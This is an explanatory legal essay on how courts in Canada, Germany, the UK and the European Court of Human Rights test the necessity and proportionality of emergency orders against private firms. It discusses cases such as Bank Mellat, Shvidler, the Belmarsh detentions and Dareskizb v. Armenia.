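# Necessity and Proportionality Limits on Emergency Powers over Private Technology Developers

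## How courts test an emergency measure against a private firm

Emergency powers are legal powers that a legislature reserves for exceptional danger, such as war, insurrection or an epidemic. They let ministers act faster and more harshly than ordinary law allows. They are best known for curfews and detention without trial, which apply to individuals, but governments also use them against companies, which own the mills, banks, networks and software that a country relies on in a crisis. An emergency measure is an order under such powers, or under urgent national-security powers used in the same way. Sanctions that take effect on a minister's signature are a common example.

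Emergency orders against firms take three forms. A halting order makes a firm stop an activity, as when a government order took two AI models offline in June 2026. A seizing order takes control of the firm or its property, as when President Harry Truman had his commerce secretary take over most US steel mills in 1952. A compelling order forces a firm to supply goods or services. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president require a manufacturer to fill a defence contract ahead of its other customers' orders. An order can also combine these forms. The detention of a yacht in the London docks in 2022 was partly a seizure and partly a halt to a business. British officials did not take ownership of the yacht or use it, but the company that owned it could no longer charter it out.

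A firm can challenge an emergency order on three grounds. It can argue that the government had no legal power to give the order, which would make the order ultra vires ("beyond the powers"). It can accept that the power exists but deny that there was an emergency of the kind the law requires, which is the threshold question. Or it can concede both points and argue that the government had no adequate justification for this particular measure. The effect of winning depends on the ground. If the court finds that the government lacked the power, the government cannot act until the legislature changes the law. A ruling that there was no emergency can invalidate everything the government did under the same declaration. If the court finds only that one measure was unjustified, the government keeps the power, and ministers may try again with a milder or better-reasoned order.

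Legal systems do not give these questions equal attention. US courts tend to ask first whether the government had the power to act, and often stop there. In Europe, a government may announce a derogation, a formal and temporary suspension of some treaty rights, and judges may then have to examine whether the emergency was real. The questions also overlap. Some statutes have a last-resort clause, which allows emergency powers only if ordinary law cannot deal with the situation, so a court applying one has to consider milder existing powers before it can find that the threshold was met. A statute may also make proportionality a condition of the power itself, as Britain's Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 does for some financial restrictions, so that ministers have no power to impose those restrictions disproportionately.

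### The proportionality test

To decide whether a measure was justified, courts in Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and much of the rest of Europe use a proportionality test. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025), a commentary by the public lawyer Mark Elliott, sets out the version that the UK's highest court confirmed in July 2025. Put in plain words, it has four questions:

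1. Is the aim important enough to justify interfering with a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without compromising the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

A measure has to pass all four parts of the proportionality test. Companies as well as people can rely on it, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of legal persons, and an asset freeze or a trading ban interferes with those possessions. The test is stricter than the older English standard of rationality, under which judges let stand any decision that a reasonable minister could have reached. A minister can weigh every relevant factor, reach a rational decision, and still lose because the measure does not strike a fair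 balance.

Most arguments about orders against firms end up focusing on the third question, the less-drastic-means test. Courts word this test differently, and the differences can decide a case.

### "As little as possible" and "equally effective"

German judges were the first to have a settled version of the necessity test. The Federal Constitutional Court's usual formula appears in a 1971 ruling on a statute that made oil importers keep reserve stocks. The court held that a restriction is necessary if the legislature could not have chosen an equally effective means that burdened the right less or not at all. An alternative that works slightly less well therefore does not count at this step. At the final balancing step, the court decides whether the extra effectiveness is worth the extra harm.

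Canada began with a test worded more strictly against governments. On 28 February 1986 the Supreme Court of Canada, in *Her Majesty the Queen v. David Edwin Oakes*, struck down section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act, which presumed that a person in possession of drugs meant to traffic in them unless that person proved otherwise. Section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows the state to limit rights if it can justify the limit, and the court used the case to set out what that justification requires. In the passage that Simon Fraser University quotes, the court said that the means should impair the right "as little as possible". That phrase leaves open how well a less restrictive alternative has to work. *Section 1* reports that many commentators were surprised by how strict the test was, since American courts kept the equivalent "least drastic means" test for the gravest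 violations and Canada now seemed to apply it to every violation. The drug law failed at an earlier step, because possession of a small quantity is not a rational basis for presuming an intention to sell.

Canadian judges relaxed the strict version later the same year. In *Edwards Books*, a 1986 case about Sunday closing of shops, they asked instead whether the law intruded as little as was reasonably possible. By 1995, in a tobacco company's challenge to advertising restrictions, they had moved close to the German formula. They would uphold a law that fell within "a range of reasonable alternatives", but warned that it might fail if the government could not explain why it had not chosen a much milder and "equally effective" measure.

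The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), then had to decide what "equally effective" meant. Alberta had issued photo-free driving licences to religious objectors until 2003, when it began to require a photograph of every driver for a facial-recognition database. Members of a Hutterite colony, who believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to sit for photographs, asked for licences without photographs, stamped as not valid for identification. The province offered to spare them from carrying or seeing the picture, but insisted on having it in the database so that nobody could obtain a second licence under another name.

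Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for a majority of four to three, loosened the test in the claimants' favour. She held that an alternative need not serve the aim to exactly the same degree, as long as it would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". Otherwise a government could define its aim so strictly that only its own measure would satisfy it. The claimants still lost at this step, because McLachlin took the aim to be minimising identity theft linked to driving licences, and any exemption would have added some risk. The dissenters thought the risk trivial, since there were only a few hundred objectors and more than 700,000 Albertans held no licence at all. The summary in the University of Toronto's *2009 SCC 37* says the holding limits the inquiry to alternatives that come closest to the government's objective, which is hard to reconcile with McLachlin's warning about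 strictly defined aims. The result depended largely on how the aim was defined, because hardly any milder measure can qualify once a court accepts that the state wants to minimise a risk rather than reduce it to a tolerable level.

The choice of wording can decide whether a measure passes the third question. Suppose a firm's payment software has a dangerous flaw. Ordering the firm to shut the software down would remove all of the risk, and placing an outside monitor in the firm would remove nine-tenths of it. Under the German formula, the monitor is not equally effective, so the shutdown passes the third question and the judges go on to ask whether removing the last tenth of the risk justifies closing a business. Under McLachlin's wording, removing nine-tenths of the risk may well count as real and substantial protection, so the shutdown can fail without any balancing.

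Some statutes instead require officials to show that less intrusive measures are not "reasonably available", which depends on what the government could actually have put in place. A monitoring scheme that would work as well as a shutdown but take six months to set up is not reasonably available against an attack expected next week. If officials could appoint a monitor tomorrow, that option is available even if some risk remains, and the parties are left to dispute how much risk the statute tolerates. Cost, staff, legal authority and the firm's willingness to cooperate are all evidence of what was available. A firm that has offered to accept conditions is therefore in a stronger position under this wording than under a strict "equally effective" rule, where a court can disregard the same offer because it leaves some risk.

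Where in the test the argument takes place also matters. The Canadian scholar Peter Hogg argued that the final balancing question was redundant, because he could not find a case that it had decided. If Hogg was right, any wording that leaves hard cases to that question favours the government. McLachlin disagreed, adopting a distinction drawn by Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court. Under this distinction, courts take the state's aim as given in the earlier questions and consider only in the last one whether achieving it is worth the damage to the right. She thought it more honest to admit when no milder means would do and then weigh the harm openly. She did so and still upheld the photograph rule.

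British judges drew on this Canadian case law. In 2013 Lord Reed asked whether a less intrusive measure could have served "without unacceptably compromising" the aim. The word "unacceptably" leaves room for an alternative that is slightly less effective. The 2025 restatement omits that word. Read literally, this moves the British test back towards counting only "equally effective" alternatives, though the change made no difference to the 2025 ruling.

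Much of the Canadian law concerns rules that apply to everyone, while an emergency order often names one company. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, courts once also applied the *Oakes* test to officials' discretionary decisions, until the Supreme Court revisited the point in 2012. Judges now ask whether the decision-maker struck a reasonable balance between the right and the aims of the statute. This test is less strict, even though a decision aimed at a single firm can be harsher than a general rule.

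### Bank Mellat: one bank shut out of a market

On 9 October 2009 the British Treasury directed everyone in the UK financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The order shut the bank out of the London market indirectly, by binding the firms it dealt with. Under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, Parliament had to approve such a direction within 28 days, the direction had to be proportionate to the risk to the national interest, and anyone affected could challenge it in the High Court. The bank lost there and in the Court of Appeal, but the UK Supreme Court set the direction aside by five votes to four in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013).

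The direction aimed to hinder the development of nuclear weapons, and the importance of that aim did not decide the case. The majority first found fault with the rational connection between the aim and the direction. Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, relied on the trial judge's finding that the risk was not specific to Bank Mellat. Any bank that finances trade may end up helping a weapons buyer, and Bank Mellat's access to London was no more dangerous than that of comparable banks. Shutting out one bank while leaving similar ones in the market therefore made little sense as a way to reduce the risk. The majority called the choice arbitrary and irrational. It also held that the damage to the bank was disproportionate to anything the direction could rationally contribute, a finding that falls under the fourth question.

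The 2008 Act gave the Treasury several less drastic options. It could have required closer checks on customers, continuing monitoring of accounts, or regular reports of transactions. The majority objected instead to the choice of target. In principle, the Treasury could have answered that objection by shutting out every comparable Iranian bank, which would have been fairer to Bank Mellat but far more drastic overall. A less-drastic-means test would never lead to that step. A firm that complains of being singled out is therefore making a different argument from one that complains of severity, and the two arguments can lead to opposite results.

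The majority was also troubled that the justification government lawyers gave in court differed from the one ministers had given Parliament, and in some respects contradicted it. The four dissenters on this part of the case, Lords Neuberger, Hope, Dyson and Reed, did not think that decisive. They gave the Treasury a wide margin of judgment, found good reasons for leaving out other Iranian banks, and concluded that the choice of target was not arbitrary. Both sides accepted much the same four-part test, but the judges split five to four over how much explanation a court may demand when a government chooses one target among several.

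### Shvidler and Dalston Projects: a wider margin

Twelve years later the same court was much more willing to accept the government's word. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, British ministers froze the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, and detained the *Phi*, a yacht owned by the company Dalston Projects. Its ultimate owner, Sergei Naumenko, said he had lost substantial income from Mediterranean charters. The government accepted that it had interfered with the claimants' rights and had to justify doing so. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court upheld the detention of the yacht unanimously and the asset freeze by four to one.

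To find a rational connection, the majority required only that a measure plausibly contribute to the combined effect of all the sanctions. Detaining the yacht easily met that standard, because Naumenko would probably have spent charter income in Russia and might come to resent a government whose war had deprived him of the boat. The case against Shvidler was weaker and rested on the signal his designation would send to him and others in the same circles. According to the passage quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Sanctions after Shvidler*, the court is "wholly unqualified in constitutional terms" to judge, in place of ministers, whether such pressure works in "subtle and invisible ways".

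That standard makes a defence like Bank Mellat's much harder to make. The bank could show that excluding it alone achieved little, because comparable banks carried the same risk. This objection weakens as the aim becomes more diffuse. When the aim is general pressure on a foreign state, and each measure counts as one contribution among many, acting against almost any target contributes something.

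Mondaq's *The UK's Hard Line on Sanctions* notes that the court gave the less-drastic-means test a single paragraph. Neither claimant could point to a milder measure, so the court concluded that none existed. In assessing fair balance, the majority admitted that the freeze was drastic and open-ended for Shvidler and his family, but reasoned that sanctions often have to be both to work. A licensing scheme could release money for basic needs.

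Lord Leggatt agreed with the majority about the yacht but dissented on the asset freeze. He considered the government's case against Shvidler too weak to show any rational connection. UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* (2025) quotes his objection to making it a crime for a man "who has done nothing unlawful" to deal with his own assets. The Law Gazette reports him saying that judges should hesitate before agreeing that a government may punish a blameless person to influence other people. He also thought the phrase "fair balance" was misleading because it suggests a common scale on which public benefit can outweigh a private wrong, when rights exist to limit such trade-offs.

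### Deference and the burden of proof

Deference is the weight a court gives to the government's own judgment. The majority in *Shvidler* deferred because ministers know more than judges about foreign policy and security and have constitutional responsibility for those fields. The weight depends on the importance of the right, how far the measure interferes with it, and how well placed the court is to judge. Canadian courts similarly give more room to a complex regulatory scheme than to a criminal statute that threatens a person's liberty. In *Shvidler* the majority gave the government a wide margin on all four questions, but insisted that the court still had to assess proportionality for itself.

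Lord Leggatt accepted some deference on foreign policy but none on the final balance, where he thought a judge who defers to the minister abdicates responsibility. Elliott, on Public Law for Everyone, thinks this is unfair to the majority, who gave weight to the ministers' views but decided the balance for themselves. He instead criticises them for calling their approach a "margin of appreciation", a term that belongs to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges supervise countries from a distance. In a domestic court, the phrase suggests that there are decisions that judges may not review. This matters to a firm because strong evidence can outweigh a minister's opinion, but cannot help if the court may not review the decision.

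On appeal, a higher court may assess proportionality afresh or only check whether the trial judge's conclusion was reasonable. The majority preferred a fresh assessment for test cases and questions of major public importance, and advised appeal courts in doubt to do both. Elliott notes that the majority did not say what to do if the two approaches give opposite answers.

The burden of proof, which is separate from deference, determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the proportionality test it formally falls on the government, but in practice the firm carries part of it because somebody has to suggest a less intrusive measure. REDRESS's *UK Supreme Court Rules Sanctions Proportionality briefing paper* (2025) records that no viable alternatives were before the court in *Shvidler*. A firm that says only that an order is excessive will probably lose at the third question.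 If it names an alternative and shows how it would work, the government has to explain why that alternative would be inadequate. This changes when a statute requires officials to rule out less intrusive measures before acting, because a court can then ask whether they looked for any.

### Late judgments and urgent applications

Final rulings can take years. ICLR's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* lists a High Court judgment in June 2010, an appeal judgment in January 2011 and the Supreme Court's decision in June 2013, three years and eight months after the Treasury's direction. Shvidler lost his case after more than three years. By the final ruling, a court has full argument and a large body of evidence, some of which may not have existed when the minister acted. In *Shvidler* the majority held that where ministers keep a measure under constant review, judges should consider everything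 filed up to the hearing. A government can therefore strengthen a weak case while the order stays in force. This has a limit, since the majority in *Bank Mellat* counted the late change of justification against the Treasury.

A firm that needs help within days must ask for an interim order, which the judge grants or refuses without finally deciding whether the measure was proportionate. In England the judge usually asks whether there is a serious issue to try, whether money could later make good the loss, and which side would suffer more from a wrong provisional decision. American judges ask whether the firm is likely to win, whether it faces irreparable harm, and whether fairness between the parties and the public interest favor an order. A firm can win a suspension and lose the case a year later, or be refused one and win the case after its customers have left. Secret evidence and predictions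 of disaster weigh more heavily at this stage, when nobody has had time to test them.

The procedural ruling in *Bank Mellat* may matter as much to firms as the substantive one. By six votes to three, the UK Supreme Court held that the Treasury should have let the bank make its case before issuing the direction. Because the order took effect at once, the right to go to court afterwards was inadequate. The duty to consult does not apply if a statute excludes it, or if consultation would be impractical or defeat the purpose of the order, as a warning might by giving the target time to move its money. The Treasury could not rely on that exception, because the bank could rearrange its affairs as easily after the direction as before it. Lords Hope, Reed and Carnwath, dissenting on this point, thought that Parliament had laid down a complete procedure and that judges should not add to it. Where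 the duty applies, a hearing beforehand is also the firm's best chance to propose a milder measure before officials decide.

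## The Belmarsh detentions and the European law of derogation

In *Bank Mellat* and *Shvidler* the British government accepted that human rights law applied in full and argued that its orders complied with it. In a grave enough emergency, a state can instead derogate under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights. This lets it suspend some Convention rights temporarily, but its measures must meet Article 15's conditions. The leading cases are about detention without trial, above all Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects between 2001 and 2005, most of them in London's Belmarsh prison. Few of the cases involve a company, but they contain most of what European judges have decided about when an emergency exists, how long it can last and how closely a measure has to fit it. The same rules govern a derogation that affects a firm.

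### The conditions in Article 15

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) lists three conditions for a valid derogation. There must be a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires. They must also be consistent with the state's other duties under international law, such as those under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty with a similar derogation clause.

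The government must also tell the secretary general of the Council of Europe, the organisation of states behind the Convention, what it has done and why. According to the European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency*, Ukraine did so on 5 June 2015, citing the emergency in the country. The notice makes the derogation public and alerts the other member states. A government that gives no official notice cannot rely on Article 15. In 1961 the court accepted a notice that arrived twelve days after the measures took effect, but in an earlier dispute over British rule in Cyprus, a delay of three months was too long.

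A state can never suspend the right to life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war), the bans on torture and slavery, or the rule against punishing someone for an act that was not a crime at the time. Later protocols give the same protection to the abolition of the death penalty and to the rule against trying a person twice for one offence. A government can, however, derogate from the rights to property, expression and a fair hearing, which are the rights companies most often rely on.

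Even when a state has derogated, judges first examine whether the measure complies with the Convention as it normally applies, and turn to Article 15 only if it does not. Governments therefore usually write in their notices that the measures "may" involve a derogation, without conceding that they do.

### How grave the danger must be

The court first defined a public emergency in *Lawless v. Ireland* in 1961, as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency which affects the whole population" and threatens the organised life of the community. Ireland had held Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), without trial from July to December 1957. The judges checked for themselves whether the facts met the definition, but they applied it generously. The IRA's campaign was at a low level, and Irish public institutions were working more or less normally. The court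 still found an emergency because a secret army was operating from Irish territory, its cross-border attacks were endangering relations with the United Kingdom, and the violence had risen alarmingly since autumn 1956.

Greece fared worse. After army officers seized power there in 1967, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined cases before they could reach the court. In its report on the *Greek Case* in 1969, the Commission listed the features of an emergency that would justify a derogation:

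1. The danger has already arrived or is about to.
2. The entire country feels its effects.
3. It puts organised community life at risk.
4. It is out of the ordinary, so that the limits on rights which the Convention always allows, for example to protect safety or health, are clearly not enough.

The Commission found that the Greek government had not shown such an emergency. The Commission's requirement that normal restrictions be clearly insufficient works much like a last-resort clause. The court has since interpreted the requirement that the whole nation be involved loosely, accepting that violence concentrated in Northern Ireland or south-east Turkey could threaten the life of the nation.

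In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), a case about the internment of suspects in Northern Ireland from August 1971, both governments agreed that there was an emergency. The court reasoned that national authorities are better placed than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists and how to respond, because they are in direct and continuous contact with the crisis. They therefore have a wide margin of appreciation, subject to European supervision. The court also said that judges should assess a measure in light of the conditions officials faced when they adopted and applied it, without the benefit of hindsight. A state need not provide every safeguard from the first day, as long as it adds them as circumstances allow.

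Governments seldom lose on the threshold question. The court's guide gives two examples of governments that did, the Greek junta and Armenia's government after the disputed 2008 election.

### Measures that the situation strictly requires

The second condition resembles the less-drastic-means test, with the word "strictly" added. Judges consider whether ordinary law would have been enough, whether the measure was a genuine response to the emergency, whether officials kept the need for it under review, and what safeguards they provided against abuse. Comparing two cases about police detention helps show how these factors work.

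In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the United Kingdom was holding terrorism suspects too long before bringing them to a judge. The government kept the practice and derogated that December. The following month police in Northern Ireland held Peter Brannigan for six days and Patrick McBride for four. In *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993) the court upheld the derogation. It regarded the extended detention as a genuine response to the violence and found that the government had kept the need for it under review. It also gave weight to the safeguards, which included access to a solicitor and the right to challenge the detention's lawfulness in court.

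Turkey lost in *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), although the danger there was if anything greater. The conflict with Kurdish separatists had killed almost 8,000 people, and the court accepted that this was an emergency. But police had held Zeki Aksoy for at least fourteen days without bringing him before a judge and without access to a lawyer, a doctor or his family. The court found that the situation did not strictly require this. It also found that the police had tortured him, which no derogation can justify. A severe emergency therefore does not excuse missing safeguards, and the same reasoning would apply to a firm that had no way to contest its closure.

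*Mehmet Hasan Altan v. Turkey* (2018) arose from the attempted military coup of July 2016. Turkey arrested Altan, an economist and journalist, and kept him in prison even after its own Constitutional Court had ruled that the evidence did not justify his detention. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the coup attempt had created an emergency but agreed with the Constitutional Court about the detention. It held that imprisonment contrary to Turkey's own law could not be strictly required by the emergency. It also held that an emergency must not become a pretext for limiting political debate.

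Later Turkish cases added another limit. In *Kavala* (2019) and *Sabuncu* (2020), the authorities had detained people under a statute that predated the emergency and had not changed. The derogation did not help the government because no emergency rule had altered the ordinary requirement of evidence. A minister who used ordinary regulatory powers against a firm would have the same difficulty relying on an unrelated derogation afterwards.

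### Why Britain derogated in 2001

The Belmarsh case arose from a gap between immigration law and criminal law. Since 1984 English judges had allowed the government to detain a foreigner awaiting deportation only for as long as the deportation reasonably took. In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996) the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a state may not send anyone to a country where they face a real risk of torture, however dangerous that person is. A foreign suspect whom Britain could neither deport nor put on trial therefore had to go free.

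After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament closed this gap in Part 4 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. The home secretary could certify a foreigner as a suspected international terrorist and detain that person indefinitely without charge. A specialist tribunal, the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), reviewed the certificates and could see secret evidence that the detainees could not. The right to liberty in Article 5 of the Convention has a closed list of exceptions, and none covered this kind of detention, so the government derogated. No other member of the Council of Europe did so in response to the attacks.

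Nine men challenged the scheme. Two had already gained their freedom by leaving the country, one for Morocco and one for France, which is why lawyers called the scheme "a prison with three walls". The rest had nowhere safe to go. On 16 December 2004, eight of the nine judges who heard the case in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for the detainees in *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department*.

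### The threshold question in the House of Lords

The detainees argued that there was no emergency of the kind Article 15 requires. They said no attack on Britain was imminent, since ministers had said they had no intelligence of a specific threat. They also said the danger was not temporary, and that official spokesmen had declined to suggest when it might end. They added that other countries with serious terrorism, including Spain, had not derogated. The attorney general replied that a group that had shown the will and capacity to strike without warning posed an imminent threat at all times, and that a government need not wait for a disaster before acting.

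Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, rejected the detainees' argument that there was no emergency, though "not without misgiving". He found that SIAC had considered the evidence and made no error of law. In *Lawless*, the Strasbourg court had upheld Ireland's 1957 finding of an emergency on much weaker facts, and he reasoned that Britain could reach the same conclusion after September 2001. He also thought the question largely political because it required predicting what people around the world might do. Baroness Hale agreed, but said that courts would have a duty to intervene if a government declared an emergency when there was patently none.

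Lord Hoffmann alone held that the threshold had not been reached. He accepted that terrorists might well commit atrocities in Britain, but he took "the life of the nation" to mean the survival of its institutions and values, not the lives of its people. He thought the Spanish Armada and Nazi Germany had threatened these in a way that terrorism did not, and wrote that "there is no doubt that we shall survive Al-Qaeda". In his view, laws such as Part 4 were the real threat to the life of the nation.

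His approach would restrict governments far more than his colleagues' would, because on his reading Britain could not derogate at all, whether it detained only foreigners or citizens too. But under his test, even attacks that killed very large numbers of people might not justify derogation, as long as Parliament and the courts kept working. An epidemic might not either, for the same reason.

### How the detainees won

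The majority decided the case on the second and third conditions of Article 15. The government had to show that the situation strictly required indefinite detention. Lord Bingham agreed that courts should give weight to the views of ministers and Parliament, but he refused to treat the choice of response as a purely political matter, especially when personal liberty was at stake.

The government's case was undermined by its own evidence, which showed that the threat came from British citizens as well as foreigners. By one estimate, more than a thousand people from the United Kingdom had attended training camps in Afghanistan over five years. A committee of senior politicians that reviewed the act in 2003 heard that nearly half of those suspected of involvement in international terrorism were British. Yet the government could not detain British suspects indefinitely and had not asked for the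 power to do so. It said in 2004 that such "draconian powers would be difficult to justify". If officials could contain the danger from British suspects by other means, the judges saw no reason why those means would not work for foreigners.

SIAC had already used one of those means when it released a detainee known as G on strict bail conditions. He had to stay at home, wear an electronic tag, telephone a security company five times a day, admit only approved visitors and keep no computer or mobile phone. The detainees said that such conditions would prevent terrorist activity, and Lord Bingham found it hard to see why they would not. He also doubted that the government really believed the detainees were so dangerous, since it allowed them to leave for France, where they could have resumed any plot.

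The comparison with British suspects carried more weight here than the comparison between banks did in *Bank Mellat*, because Lord Rodger directly considered whether the measure could simply be widened. He reasoned that if foreign and British suspects posed a similar threat, the situation required detaining both groups or neither. SIAC had leaned towards detaining both. Lord Rodger instead deferred to the government's judgment that it could not justify detaining British suspects, and concluded that it did not need to detain the foreign suspects either. A firm can make the same argument if officials manage an equal risk at a competitor with inspections or reporting duties.

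The scheme also failed because it was discriminatory. Britain had derogated from the right to liberty but not from Article 14, which forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights. Detaining people because of their nationality, when the danger did not depend on nationality, breached that article and a similar clause in the UN covenant, so the scheme was inconsistent with Britain's other international duties.

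Lord Walker dissented. He thought there was no reason to set the threshold very high, because the response had to be strictly proportionate. He would have judged necessity in a precautionary way when the enemy relies on secrecy and surprise. He considered the difference between citizens and foreigners fundamental, since a citizen has a right to live in the country and would have no way out of indefinite detention. He also relied on the safeguards, including SIAC's regular reviews and an expiry date, and on the small number of people affected. The government had certified only seventeen in almost three years. Liberty, a civil rights group supporting the detainees, took the same number as a sign that there was no grave emergency. Both readings are possible, and a government that uses its emergency powers against only one or two firms can expect the same dispute.

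The House of Lords quashed the derogation order and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so the ruling did not free anyone. Most of the remaining detainees left custody in March 2005, when Parliament replaced Part 4 with control orders, which restricted suspects of any nationality.

### The Strasbourg judgment and emergencies that last for years

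The detainees took their case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg because their victory in the House of Lords had brought them neither release nor compensation. The British government, unusually, argued there that its own highest court had been wrong. The Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's largest formation, ruled in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* in February 2009. It said it would depart from the House of Lords' decision only if the British judges had misapplied Article 15 or reached a manifestly unreasonable conclusion, and it agreed with them on both main questions.

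The government argued that the House of Lords should have allowed ministers a wider margin of appreciation. The Grand Chamber replied that this doctrine governs relations between the Strasbourg court and national authorities, and cannot apply in the same way between a country's own judges and ministers. The UK Supreme Court's use of the term in *Shvidler* is hard to reconcile with that answer. The government also offered new reasons for detaining only foreigners, including the fear that detaining British Muslims would help extremists to recruit, but the Grand Chamber rejected them for lack of evidence.

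On whether an emergency existed, the European Court of Human Rights found it striking that only Britain had derogated, but left each government to assess the danger to its own people. It held that an attack can be imminent even when nobody knows the date, and noted that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown that the danger was real. It rejected Lord Hoffmann's definition because it had previously accepted emergencies that did not endanger state institutions to that degree.

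The ruling on duration has the widest consequences. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, has said that derogating measures must be exceptional and temporary. The Grand Chamber said its case law had never expressly required an emergency to be temporary, and that the one in Northern Ireland had lasted for many years. It held that Britain's measures, adopted soon after the attacks and reviewed by Parliament every year, were not invalid on the ground that they weren't temporary.

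Duration still counts when judges decide whether a measure is proportionate. In *Marshall v. the United Kingdom* (2001) the court upheld the Northern Irish derogation again, but said that "special vigilance" was needed because almost nine years had passed since Brannigan and McBride were detained. In *Baş v. Turkey* (2020) it added that it must apply the "strictly required" condition more stringently as an emergency loses intensity. A closure order that is lawful in the first month may therefore become unlawful by the twentieth, even if its terms have not changed. This protection depends on someone bringing a new challenge, and it is weak against a danger that does not subside.

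Most of the applicants won compensation, but ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009) notes that the court explicitly awarded far less than usual. The court explained that the government had devised the scheme in good faith during an emergency, when it had a duty to protect the public.

### What a derogation would add against a firm

Britain had to derogate because the right to liberty leaves little room for new restrictions. The Grand Chamber refused to weigh the detainees' liberty against public safety under Article 5, since a detention either falls within the listed exceptions or breaches the right. The rights that firms rely on are more flexible. Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 lets a state take property in the public interest and control its use in the general interest. Article 10 allows restrictions on expression that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society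 for aims such as national security, public safety or health. Governments can therefore usually defend an asset freeze, a trading ban or a limit on publication under the normal proportionality test. The Strasbourg court already gives them great latitude over takings of property, as its nationalisation cases show.

A derogation would matter only for a measure that fails this normal test. A government that seized a factory and refused to pay for it would ordinarily have great difficulty showing a fair balance. If it derogated, it could argue instead that the emergency strictly required seizure without payment, but that is hard to show when it could pay later. A derogation might be more useful for procedure, for example to postpone hearings while the courts cannot sit. To derogate, the government has to announce what it is doing and prove an emergency. Lord Walker, although he sided with the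 government in the Belmarsh case, observed that derogating opens the door to judicial scrutiny "even wider".

A derogation from property rights would also leave the ban on discrimination in place. Lord Walker quoted an example from the barrister Rabinder Singh, in which a state facing an economic crisis suspends the right to property and then seizes the possessions of Jewish people alone. Lord Walker agreed that taking from fewer people would not make the measure more proportionate, but he added that identical treatment can also be unfair, since a levy of £10,000 on every adult would hit the poor far harder than the rich. An emergency order that applied only to foreign-owned firms would need a reason connected with the danger, such as evidence that a foreign government controls them.

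The clearest derogation ruling about a company concerns a halting order. In March 2008, after protests over a presidential election in Armenia turned violent and ten people died, the president declared a twenty-day state of emergency in the capital, Yerevan. His decree limited media reports on state and internal affairs to official information. Dareskizb, which published the opposition daily *Haykakan Zhamanak*, sent an edition to the printers on the night of 3 March. National security officers there read it and stopped the printing without giving a reason. Ten days later the president narrowed the ban to "obviously false or destabilising information" and calls to join illegal activities. The company tried again to print the newspaper, and the officers again refused to allow it.

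The company then could not find a court to hear its complaint. The Administrative Court said that only the Constitutional Court could review the decree, and the Constitutional Court said that a private company had no standing to request a review. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), the company won on every main point. The judges held that the government had not shown that the demonstrations threatened the life of the nation. Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog on the European Court's work, explains that the police had helped to escalate the violence by using excessive force against initially peaceful protesters.

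Because the derogation was invalid, the court applied the normal rules and found breaches of the rights to free expression and access to a court. According to the summary in Law and Pluralism's *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia*, a state cannot keep the public from hearing views that are neither hate speech nor incitement to violence, even on national security grounds. That principle protects a newspaper much more than it would protect a factory. The ruling also came thirteen years after the ban, and the court dismissed the company's claim for financial losses.

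### Turkey's closures and seizures after 2016

Turkey used emergency powers against businesses on a far larger scale. The government blamed the coup attempt of July 2016 on followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen and issued decrees that closed newspapers, broadcasters, private schools and other institutions and transferred their assets to the state. Trustees took control of hundreds of companies allegedly linked to the movement, and the state's Savings Deposit Insurance Fund later took over as trustee.

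The European Court of Human Rights has said much less about these firms than about the people whom Turkey jailed or dismissed. Individuals, among them journalists, judges and a dismissed employee, brought all the post-coup Turkish cases in the court's 2023 guide. The court's *Article 15* page lists two newer cases, both from 2024, about a curfew in France and diplomatic immunity in Turkey. One reason for the gap is that owners of closed institutions, like dismissed workers, had to apply to a Turkish commission before they could go to the court. Turkey had set up the commission to review dismissals and closures under the decrees. In 2017 the court turned away a dismissed teacher, Gökhan Köksal, because he had not yet applied to it.

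The most useful ruling for a seized firm is probably *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020), about a man who lost his job under an emergency decree. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the coup attempt could justify a simplified procedure for immediate dismissals. But the Turkish courts had not examined his arguments in any depth, although the decree did not limit their power to do so, and the derogation could not excuse that failure. According to the court's guide, judges should read an emergency decree as leaving them enough power to prevent arbitrary treatment unless it clearly and explicitly excludes review. The court took that rule from an earlier case about UN sanctions, in which one of the applicants was a company. On this reasoning, a Turkish judge who simply accepted an official's statement that a company had terrorist links would have denied its owners a fair hearing. *Pişkin* does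 not settle whether the emergency strictly required the seizure itself.

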